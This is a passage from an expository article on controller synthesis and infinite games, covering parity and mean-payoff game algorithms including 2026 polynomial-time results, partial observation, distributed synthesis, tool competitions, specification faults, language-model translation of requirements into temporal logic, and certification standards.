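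In 2017 Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain and three colleagues found an algorithm that runs in *quasipolynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The exponent in the new bound grows with the logarithm of d instead of with d. With 64 different numbers, the exponent is 6 plus a small constant, compared with 63 in the older bound. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024), a series of blog posts on the decade's best results, includes the algorithm and describes its near-polynomial running time as surprising.

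The algorithm did not settle the same question for mean-payoff games, in which each move carries a weight and the players compete over the long-run average. Allamigeon, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields*, point out that parity games are a subclass of mean-payoff games, but that nobody knows how to translate mean-payoff games into parity games efficiently. Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan asked in 1988 whether mean-payoff games have a polynomial-time algorithm. According to Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, the fastest algorithms known before the autumn of 2026 either were fast only for small weights or made random choices and took slightly less than exponential time.

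Solvers perform much better in practice than these bounds suggest. *Strategy iteration*, for example, starts with any memoryless strategy, computes the opponent's best reply, switches to moves that would do better against it, and repeats. It can take exponentially many rounds on specially built games, but *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) describes it as remarkably efficient on ordinary ones and helps to explain why. After small random changes to the weights of any game, a variant of the method takes polynomial time on average, so the bad cases depend on exact coincidences between weights. This explanation doesn't apply well to parity games, because translating them into mean-payoff games produces weights of very different sizes. Random changes large enough to matter for the biggest weights would be far larger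 than the smallest weights.

Priority promotion is one of the leading practical methods for solving parity games. *Priority Promotion with Parysian flair* (Benerecetti, Dell'Erba and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a quasipolynomial algorithm to also get a good worst-case bound.

### Turning a parity game into a mean-payoff game

The translation gives every move out of a state with number p the weight (−n)^p, where n is the number of states in the game. Even numbers give positive weights, odd numbers give negative ones, and each step up in number multiplies the size of the weight by n. The controller's goal is a high average weight.

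Both kinds of game have memoryless optimal strategies. If both players use them, the play eventually repeats a loop that visits each of its states once. Let p be the largest number on this loop. A state with number p contributes n^p to the total if p is even and −n^p if p is odd. The loop has at most n − 1 other states, and any contribution of the opposite sign has size at most n^(p−1). These contributions add up to at most (n − 1) × n^(p−1) in size, which is less than n^p, so they cannot change the sign of the total. The average is therefore positive exactly when p is even, which is when the controller wins the parity game.

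In the five-state graph that illustrated Zielonka's recursion, n is 5 and the weights are as follows:

| State | Number | Weight of its moves | Best average for the controller | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | −5 | 10 | controller |
| q | 4 | 625 | −125 | environment |
| r | 2 | 25 | 10 | controller |
| s | 3 | −125 | −125 | environment |
| t | 2 | 25 | 25 | controller |

From p, the controller alternates between r and p forever, for an average of (25 − 5)/2 = 10. Moving to q would give 625 on the next step, but the environment could then move to s and stay there, where each step gives −125. The signs of the averages match the winning regions from the recursion.

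Translating a parity game into a mean-payoff game can produce very large weights. With a million states and priorities up to 20, the largest weight is 10¹²⁰. That weight has only 121 digits, so the translated game is still short to write down, but an algorithm whose running time grows with the value of the weights is too slow to be useful here. This is why the older algorithms for mean-payoff games did not give a fast algorithm for parity games.

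### The results of autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among them a family of quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. One of these algorithms finds the states from which a player can secure an average payoff of at least zero, even if some moves are random. It runs in time 2^O((log L)²), where L is the length of the input in bits. This is a great improvement in theory, but for L = 1,000 and a constant of 1 in the exponent, the bound is still about 10³⁰ operations.

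Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached a similar result independently by a more general route. In many games, the correct values of the states are a *fixed point* of value iteration, meaning that another round leaves them unchanged. Value iteration approaches this point but can take exponentially many rounds. Soleymani and Farina instead enclose it in a cube with one dimension for each state. In each round, their algorithm cuts an eighth off one end of every state's range without losing the true value. Each round leaves seven-eighths of the width, so about 104 rounds reduce it to a millionth. Deciding which end to cut is hard because the result of updating one state depends on the values of the others. This step takes quasipolynomial time.

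OpenAI followed in November with an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier polynomial-time algorithms were only *weakly* polynomial, because they need more arithmetic steps when the input numbers have more digits. The new algorithm is *strongly* polynomial, so its number of steps depends only on the number of variables and inequalities.

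Researchers already knew of a link to games. As Allamigeon and colleagues recall, a 2014 result showed that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would also solve mean-payoff games in polynomial time, if it belonged to a broad class of combinatorial methods. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, took a different route and reused a construction from inside OpenAI's algorithm. For games without random moves, their method works in five steps:

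1. Replace the long-run average with a discounted total, in which each move counts slightly less than the one before.
2. Choose any memoryless strategy for each player. Compute what the first player's strategy guarantees and what the second player's strategy concedes. The true value of every state lies between these two bounds.
3. Use the bounds to improve both strategies, so that the largest gap between the bounds falls by at least half.
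4. Repeat step 3 until the gap is zero. Both strategies are then optimal for the discounted game.
5. If the discount was close enough to 1, the strategies are also optimal for the long-run average. Lu and colleagues show how to calculate such a discount in advance.

Repeated halving does not normally reach zero, but it does here because each gap comes from a pair of memoryless strategies and can therefore take only certain values. Lu and colleagues prove that these values fall into a polynomial number of clusters, and that halving passes through each cluster in a polynomial number of rounds. The bound doesn't depend on the discount or the size of the weights.

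Step 3 uses OpenAI's construction to find another fixed point. The algorithm proposes a value for each state and checks whether an update would raise or lower it. Only the states whose proposals are furthest from their true values are sure to give the right direction, and the algorithm has no information about which states these are. It therefore takes a vote among a huge pool of guesses, stored in compressed form, and gives more weight to guesses that have done well.

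Lu and colleagues do not mention parity games, but their result applies to them through the translation above, so a computer can solve any parity game in polynomial time. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (October 2026) still described this as a longstanding open problem. It also noted that a polynomial-time algorithm for discounted games gives one for parity games, by a reduction that Marcin Jurdziński published in 1998. Step 4 provides such an algorithm for discounted games.

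The same construction also covers games with random moves. Soleymani and Farina explain that a polynomial-time method for their fixed-point problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for turn-based stochastic parity and mean-payoff games, and Lu and colleagues' version of the construction meets Soleymani and Farina's conditions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games with perfect information among the November results. Lu and colleagues give a bound for stochastic games that doesn't depend on the size of the numbers, but its exponent doubles with each random state, so with ten random states the exponent is about a thousand times as large as with none.

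An engineer needs the controller as well as the name of the winner. Dorfman and Zwick proved that knowing the value of every state in a mean-payoff game does not make finding the optimal strategies essentially easier. Even an optimal strategy for one player is little help in finding the other's. Lu and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem by returning strategies for both players.

The algorithm is impractical as written. The number of proposals the construction makes can grow with the 60th power of the number of states, and the constants in the proof are so large that a single state would already require more than 10²⁸ proposals. Lu and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work, and later versions may be much faster. For now, recursion, strategy iteration and priority promotion remain the practical choices.

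Methods designed for parity games may keep an advantage. Allamigeon and colleagues counted the combinatorial patterns possible in each kind of problem, as a measure of how much an algorithm has to distinguish. For n points in a fixed dimension D, the number of patterns grows roughly as n^(D²n) for linear programs and mean-payoff games, but only as n^(Dn) for parity games.

### Why a faster solver leaves the game as large as before

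"Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the size of the game, which the tool has to build first. Suppose a formula of length ℓ produces a game with n = 2^(2^ℓ) states and d = 2^ℓ different numbers. An older algorithm that takes n^d steps needs 2^(2^(2ℓ)) steps, while one that takes n^c steps, for some constant c, needs 2^(c × 2^ℓ). The second figure is much smaller, but both are doubly exponential in ℓ. With ℓ = 6, the game has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, and storing one byte for each would take about 18 million terabytes.

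Most games that engineers solve also have simpler objectives than parity. Algorithms for safety, Büchi and GR(1) games already ran in polynomial time, so the long running times for the bus arbiter did not come from the difficulty of parity games. The new results matter most for specifications that need many priorities but still produce a game small enough to store.

### Controllers that see only part of the state

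The games so far assume that the controller knows the current state. Real sensors miss things, and a controller that cannot tell two states apart has to choose the same action in both.

Suppose that vehicle A cannot see vehicle B in the corridor, and that the two usual assumptions hold: B never enters while A is inside, and B is outside infinitely often. With a full view, A can get through for ever. Without one, it has to keep track of every state that the play might be in:

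1. The play starts in WW-A. A knows this, so it can safely enter.
2. B has to wait, and A leaves. The play is now in WW-B.
3. B either waits or enters, so A knows only that the play is in WW-A or WC-A.
4. Entering would cause a crash if the state were WC-A, so A waits. After B's next turn, the play is again in WW-A or WC-A.

A therefore gets through only once. A sensor that showed whether the corridor was occupied would solve the problem. Designers can thus also use the analysis to work out which sensors the system needs.

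The general method builds a new game whose states are these sets of possible states. A game with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, which is 255 for the eight states of the corridor and more than 10³⁰ for a game with 100 states. John Reif proved in the 1980s that any algorithm for these games needs exponential time in the worst case, even if the controller only has to reach a target. So the polynomial-time algorithms of 2026 do not extend to them.

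For LTL specifications, however, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi showed that synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case whether the controller has a full or a limited view. The translation from a formula to a deterministic automaton already tracks sets of possibilities, and it can track the hidden signals at the same time.

Designers can also limit the controller's memory. Asadi and Chatterjee extend their work on concurrent games to controllers with a partial view and a fixed amount of memory. A program can check a proposed strategy for such a controller in polynomial time, whereas the earlier check needed an oracle. The strategy still has to be proposed first, and a controller with more memory might do better.

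### Several controllers with different views

In a distributed system, each component has its own controller, which sees only its own inputs. The designer wants controllers that together meet a single specification. In 1990 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that this problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every specification, whether suitable controllers exist.

Their proof makes two controllers imitate a computer. A *configuration* is a snapshot of the computer's entire memory at one step of its program. The controllers can't communicate, and each has a private input from the environment. The specification requires the following:

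- Each controller outputs the computer's configurations one by one, starting with the first, and moves to the next when its private input tells it to.
- If both controllers are outputting the configuration with the same number, their outputs must match.
- If one controller is exactly one configuration ahead, its output must follow from the other's by the rules of the program.

Neither controller can observe how far the other has got, so each must be able to pass either comparison. They can pass every comparison only by outputting the program's true sequence of configurations. If we also require that no configuration is the program's last, suitable controllers exist exactly when the program runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

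Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe later showed that the synthesis problem is undecidable for any system whose layout contains an *information fork*, which is a pair of controllers that can each receive information from the environment that is hidden from the other. An algorithm exists for every other layout.

Suppose one designer programs both vehicles in the corridor, and each vehicle receives delivery orders over a private radio channel. This layout has an information fork. If B can also receive A's channel, B has all of A's information and the fork disappears. There is also no fork in a pipeline, where only the first controller receives input from the environment and each controller passes signals to the next. Controllers in systems without a fork can be ordered from best to worst informed.

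Even decidable synthesis problems can be impractical to solve, because each additional controller in a pipeline can add another exponential to the running time. Designers therefore usually avoid the general problem. They can use bounded synthesis, which leaves finitely many candidates even if the layout has a fork. They can also write a separate specification for each controller, as Xu and colleagues did for the two halves of an aircraft's power system. This second method fails if the designer divides responsibilities wrongly, even when suitable controllers exist.

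### What tools can handle

SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools, runs each tool on a shared collection of specifications with a time limit for each. Separate tracks cover LTL formulas, ready-made parity games and tasks that end. Some LTL tracks require a tool only to decide whether a controller exists (realisability), while others require it to produce one. Strix won the main LTL track for several years, until SemML beat it in the realisability tracks in 2024.

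The number of specifications a tool solves is hard to relate to engineering problems. Many of the competition's specifications come in families, such as arbiters for two, three, four or more clients, so a slightly faster tool may solve only one more member of each family.

The number of states can also be a misleading measure of how hard a game is to solve, because the game's regularity and the choices it offers matter as much as its size. Kwiatkowska and colleagues could solve far larger turn-based games than concurrent games in which both players had real choices in almost every state.

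A more useful measure is how much each added component increases synthesis time. Going from ten to twelve masters on the computer bus multiplied the time by 14, and adding one generator, with its associated equipment, to the aircraft controller multiplied it by 100. At the same rate of growth, the bus arbiter for all 16 masters would have taken nearly six months. Later researchers did reach 16, partly by using a more compact specification, so an engineer whose tool runs out of time may gain more from a better model than from a faster computer.

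### Ways to handle larger games

**Symbolic methods** use decision diagrams to avoid listing every state. If each of 30 vehicles can be inside or outside a corridor, there are about 1 billion combinations of positions. A decision diagram for "at most one vehicle is inside" checks the vehicles in order and tracks only whether one has already been found inside, so it needs about two nodes per vehicle, or 60 in all. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' robot model was built several thousand times faster with symbolic methods, but the gain depends on how regular the model is. Some sets have no small diagram, and a poor variable order can make the diagram exponentially large even for a simple set.

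**Exploring on demand** avoids building the whole game. The synthesis tool Strix starts from the initial state, adds other states only as needed, and stops once the part it has built is enough to decide the winner. If the controller has a simple winning strategy, Strix may never build most of the game. It uses heuristics to choose which states to explore next, and a bad choice wastes time.

SemML uses machine learning for these guesses. Each state of its game describes what the controller still has to achieve, in terms of the original formula. A learned model uses this description to predict which moves are promising. A wrong prediction can't produce an incorrect controller, because the model only affects the order of exploration and the tool still solves the game exactly. SemML's developers report that it solved more of the competition's specifications than Strix and was much faster on the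 larger ones. The guidance may help less with specifications unlike those used in training.

**Composition** splits the specification into parts. If two requirements constrain different outputs, a tool can synthesise a separate controller for each, and the two can run side by side even if they read the same inputs. Ten independent components with three Boolean variables each have 2³⁰ (about a billion) combined states, but only 10 × 2³ = 80 when treated separately. Components are rarely this independent, and splitting the aircraft controller saved no time unless the tool synthesised both halves in parallel. The advantage of splitting would grow with the size of the system.

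**Infinite-state solvers** handle numbers directly instead of dividing them into a finite set of values. Suppose a robot at distance x from its charger can move 2 metres closer in each round, and the environment can then push it back by at most 1. An ordinary attractor computation first adds the distances from which the robot can arrive in one round, then those from which it needs two, and so on for ever. In *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration* (2024), Philippe Heim and Rayna Dimitrova avoid this by looking for a short strategy that always makes progress. Here, each round brings the robot at least 1 metre closer, so it will arrive from any distance, and the solver can add all distances in one step. Their prototype outperformed earlier tools on a range of test problems. The general problem is undecidable, so such a solver may run for ever on some games.

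**Universal safety controllers** reduce the computation needed for large plant models. The usual method combines the specification with a complete model of the plant and solves the resulting game, which has to be repeated whenever the plant changes. *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (Finkbeiner, Metzger, Nayak and Schmuck, 2025) solves a game built from the specification alone. It attaches a *prophecy* to each of the controller's moves, which is a condition on what the plant must do afterwards for the move to be safe. In the corridor, the move "enter" would carry the prophecy that B is outside and will stay there while A is inside. For a particular plant, the tool only has to check which prophecies hold in each state, which is a verification problem. If B is later replaced by a different vehicle, the designer repeats the check but not the synthesis. The method covers only safety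 requirements, so it is not enough for a controller that must also make progress.

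## What the guarantee covers and where it fails

A synthesised controller comes with a conditional guarantee. If the real environment does only what the model allows, and the running code follows the synthesised strategy, then the system meets the written specification. Yin and colleagues write the part that synthesis proves as

∀ρ ∈ L(Σ_C): ρ ⊨ φ

Here Σ_C is the model under controller C, L(Σ_C) is the set of its runs, and ρ ⊨ φ means run ρ satisfies the specification φ.

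The proof covers only the model and the formula, so A's controller can still cause an accident in a real corridor. B's brakes may fail, so that B does something the model rules out. A programmer may connect two sensors the wrong way round, so that the code no longer follows the strategy. A pedestrian may also walk through the corridor, and because the specification doesn't cover pedestrians, the controller can meet it even if A hits one.

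### Faults in the specification

If a designer leaves out a requirement, the tool may do anything on that point, as with the arbiter that granted access nobody had requested. A designer can also write a specification that the controller satisfies without doing anything useful. *Realizability Is Not Enough* analyses an example of a coffee machine that must keep making coffee although its grinder sometimes fails.

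Without assumptions, the grinder can fail at every attempt, so no controller exists. The designer therefore wants to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Let *a* be true when the machine starts to grind, and *c* when it reports success. A first version of the assumption is

GF(*a* → X *c*)

This is too weak. The implication is true whenever the machine is not grinding. If the controller does something else between attempts, such as recording the failure, the grinder can fail every time without breaking the assumption. The natural repair is to replace *a* with a proposition *p* that becomes true at the first attempt and stays true until grinding succeeds:

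GF(*p* → X *c*)

But now the controller can stop trying after one failure. Then *p* stays true forever and *c* never becomes true, so the assumption is false and the controller no longer has to make coffee. The tool still reports that the specification is realisable.

A third version drops the assumption and guarantees only that, infinitely often, either the machine makes coffee or an attempt fails. The researchers compared such formulations on a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, a quadcopter and a mobile robot with an arm. Only this version produced a usable controller in every comparison. However, a machine whose grinder always fails meets this weaker guarantee without making any coffee.

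A *well-separation* check can detect this kind of fault before synthesis. It keeps the assumptions but replaces the guarantees with an impossible one, so the controller can win only by making an assumption false. An ordinary GR(1) solver can then decide whether the controller can do so. The corridor's two usual assumptions pass the check, because B can always leave and then stay outside. They fail if the designer adds the assumption that B is inside infinitely often, because A can park in the corridor.

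A specification that fails this check may still produce a good controller, so the software in *Realizability Is Not Enough* treats a failure only as a warning. It then searches the controller itself for deadlocks, breaches of the rules for starting actions and reporting their outcomes, and states from which no path leads to the goal. If it confirms any of these, it does not generate code for the robot.

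Other checks explain why no controller exists. *Spectra* (2019) describes a specification language whose tools can compute an *unrealisable core*, a set of guarantees that no controller can meet together but that becomes achievable if any one is dropped. In the corridor without assumptions, the core consists of "no crash" and "A is inside infinitely often". The requirement that A is also outside infinitely often does not contribute to the conflict. An engineer using Spectra can also step through a counterstrategy interactively, or view a smaller summary of it.

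Simulation also helps with realisable specifications. *Realizability Is Not Enough* describes work by Maoz and colleagues that generates scenarios to show what each element of a specification means in a synthesised controller. An engineer who saw A park in the corridor would probably notice the missing requirement, but only if they knew what to expect. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) presents techniques that produce reports for engineers to check, and acknowledges that these techniques cannot detect an engineer's misunderstanding of what the system is for.

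Some evidence suggests that people can learn to write these specifications. Third-year undergraduates on a project course wrote 78 of them for six Lego robots, and *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017) used them to test the speed of synthesis algorithms. That test did not measure whether the formulas expressed what the students meant. In a case study on a robot forklift, *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) extended GR(1) with ready-made patterns for common requirements, which save engineers some of the encoding.

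### Language models as translators

Language models can turn plain requirements into temporal logic, but the requirement itself may be ambiguous. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant". The grant could come at the same moment, at the next moment, or at any later moment:

- G(*r* → *g*)
- G(*r* → X *g*)
- G(*r* → XF *g*)

A controller for the first formula must react instantly, while one for the third may delay each grant for as long as it likes.

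In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 requirements from real software documents and had each of six language models translate every requirement five times. They judged the 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. With five attempts, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but someone has to pick it out. All six models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

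The most common faults were omitted parts of the requirement (32 cases) and badly formulated propositions (29). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement. One requirement allowed manual override of an automatic mode except under two special conditions. GPT 5-mini produced

G((*a* ∧ ¬*e* ∧ ¬*h*) → X *p*)

where *a* means that the automatic mode is active, *e* and *h* are the two conditions, and *p* means that the system permits override. The formula requires permission when neither condition holds, but it does not forbid permission when one does. A synthesised controller could therefore permit override all the time. Only 17% of the attempts at this requirement were correct.

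Translation accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that its method reproduced the reference formula exactly for about 95% to 97% of the sentences in three academic collections, but those formulas are short and contain abstract placeholders. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that accuracy fell severely when a translation also had to refer to the conditions of a concrete system. Small models that a company can run on its own computers may need help. Andresel and colleagues tested four, which translated between 7% and 69% of 70 requirements correctly without it. Their software adds relevant examples, restricts the output to valid formulas, and checks that the formulas do not contradict one another. The consistency check only confirms that some run satisfies all the formulas, so an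 unrealisable specification can pass it.

Requirements for several players can also be ambiguous. "The two vehicles can keep getting through" might mean that each can do so alone, or that they can do so together. In the corridor without assumptions, only the second is true. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, tested how well language models translate sentences into ATL and ATL*. The best commercial model scored 86%, and a small model they had trained on such sentences scored 84%. On sentences with two valid readings, where the model had to give both, the scores fell to 68% and 63%. The test had only 31 such sentences, and a language model graded the answers. It agreed with human experts on 82% of those they also checked.

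A wrong translation can pass through the rest of the process unnoticed. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a language model translated 57 difficult plain-language specifications. On average over three runs, about 9 translations were provably equivalent to a handwritten version, 9 were provably different and 13 had invalid syntax. The comparison ran out of time or memory on the other 26. Some of the translations that differed may be legitimate readings of ambiguous text. The model then designed circuits from its own translations. A checker proved that about 34 circuits met the translated specification, but only about 26 of these provably met the handwritten one. The other eight or so were proved correct against a formula that may not have been the intended one.

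### When the environment breaks an assumption

When an assumption is broken, how much of the guarantee still holds depends on the kind of assumption. Under the strict reading of GR(1), the controller must still meet its safety guarantees after a recurring assumption is broken. If B enters the corridor and never leaves, A has to wait forever, but it still must not crash. If B instead drives in while A is inside, B breaks a safety assumption, and the specification requires nothing of A from then on.

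A monitor can detect a broken safety assumption immediately and trigger an emergency response if the designer has provided one. It can never confirm that a recurring assumption has failed, because B might still leave later.

*Robust* strategies keep some of the guarantees when some recurring assumptions fail. Designers can specify them by counting, with conditions such as "if at least two doors keep opening, the robot must keep visiting at least two rooms". Krishna and colleagues calculate that the known method for finding such strategies can take doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees. Their adaptive controller avoids this running time by choosing among strategies prepared in advance.

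The monitor gives each door a score to estimate whether it will keep opening. The score returns to 1 whenever the door opens and shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step while it stays shut. Each opening also makes later shrinking slower, so a door that has opened often can stay shut longer before its score gets low. With the settings used in the experiments, five steps with the door shut reduce the score to 0.05 if the door has opened once, but only to 0.73 if it has opened twenty times.

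Krishna and colleagues tested the controller only on small games, with at most 54 states and three assumptions, and preparing the strategies for the hardest game took 46 minutes. While the controller is still learning, it may follow a strategy that achieves fewer guarantees than it could. All the strategies keep the play inside the winning region, but only if the environment's moves are all in the model. Adaptation therefore helps with a door that stays shut but doesn't protect against an obstacle missing from the model.

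### Controllers that are hard to inspect

Engineers may want to read a controller before they trust it, but synthesis can produce one with thousands of states that have no meaningful names. Researchers usually represent a strategy as a *Mealy machine*, a type of finite-state machine, and measure its complexity by the number of memory states.

Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, argues that the number of memory states can understate or overstate a strategy's complexity. A memoryless strategy has only one memory state, but it may need a huge table of moves. For a robot that has to reach the centre of a grid extending 100 squares in each direction, the table has over 40,000 entries, although a person could describe the strategy in a sentence. Conversely, a strategy that repeats one action 1,000 times before taking another needs 1,001 memory states, but a programmer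 can write it with a simple counter.

A *decision tree* represents the first strategy much more compactly. It tests whether the robot is right of the centre, then left of it, then above it, and gives a direction as soon as the results determine one. These three tests are enough for a grid of any size. The tree for the car-following controller has thousands of nodes and fits on a small computer, but an engineer still can't read it at a glance. More complicated tests make a tree smaller, but each one is harder to understand.

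Mealy machines with counters shorten the second kind of strategy. Programs are another readable form, though Randour notes that methods for producing them depend closely on how the designer wrote the original model. Neural networks can perform well but are hard to interpret and verify. Randomness can sometimes replace memory. For example, the robot that must keep visiting two rooms can toss a coin at the junction each time, but it succeeds with probability 1 instead of in every possible run.

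Compressing the controller must also preserve the guarantee. *Realizability Is Not Enough* proves that its method for merging states leaves the sequences of actions unchanged, so the smaller controller keeps the guarantees of the one the software audited.

### Independent checks and certification

A synthesis tool may contain bugs, so its output needs a separate check. A model checker can compare the circuit with the original specification, and the result doesn't depend on the synthesis tool being correct.

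*Natural Synthesis* relies entirely on such a check. Language models write circuits in Verilog, a standard hardware language, without any guarantee of correctness. Separate programs translate and check each circuit, and any violation goes back to the model as feedback. If the specification is unrealisable, the model has to write a counterstrategy, which the checker also verifies. With two rounds of feedback, GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of the 1,586 problems from the 2025 synthesis competition, compared with 1,297 for the competition's winner.

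The check can run out of time. It also can't find a missing requirement, because it uses the same specification as the synthesis. The researchers could check designs meant for any number of components only with particular numbers of them, which does not prove that larger versions work. A proof about a circuit description or source code doesn't cover faults that a compiler, processor or sensor introduces later.

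Safety standards also require evidence about these steps. In aviation, DO-178C requires developers to trace code to requirements and test it against them. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the result. Under the supplement DO-333, developers can replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs if the method is sound and they justify its assumptions, but they must still run tests on the target computer. Synthesised code can be awkward to trace because one controller state may serve several requirements.

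The railway software standard EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, and the general industrial standard IEC 61508 classify tools by the harm their errors could do. Code generators belong to the strictest class, T3, because their output becomes part of the running software. Developers need either evidence that such a tool works as specified or other measures to deal with errors in its output. Aviation rules are likewise much stricter for a tool that could insert an error than for one that could only fail to detect one. A checker may therefore be easier to qualify than a complicated synthesis tool.

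### Does synthesis only move the work?

A common objection is that synthesis only moves work from programming to specification. The bus arbiter supports this, since its specification was short but hard to write. Verification needs a specification too, but an incomplete one is often good enough. An engineer who designs an arbiter by hand will probably not grant access that nobody requested, even if no document forbids it. A synthesis tool may do so unless the specification rules it out, so its users have to write down more.

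*Realizability Is Not Enough* replies that engineers write the specification once, while the robot can run the resulting controller many times. The robot can also run a handwritten controller many times, so this reply is weak by itself. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* makes the better argument that engineers don't have to rebuild the system from scratch when the specification changes. They also learn about conflicting requirements before anyone writes code, as with the robot that could not obey all its rules for herding cats and dogs. These advantages matter most when requirements change often and interact in ways that are hard to foresee. For a simple controller that rarely changes, writing it by hand and verifying it may take less work.
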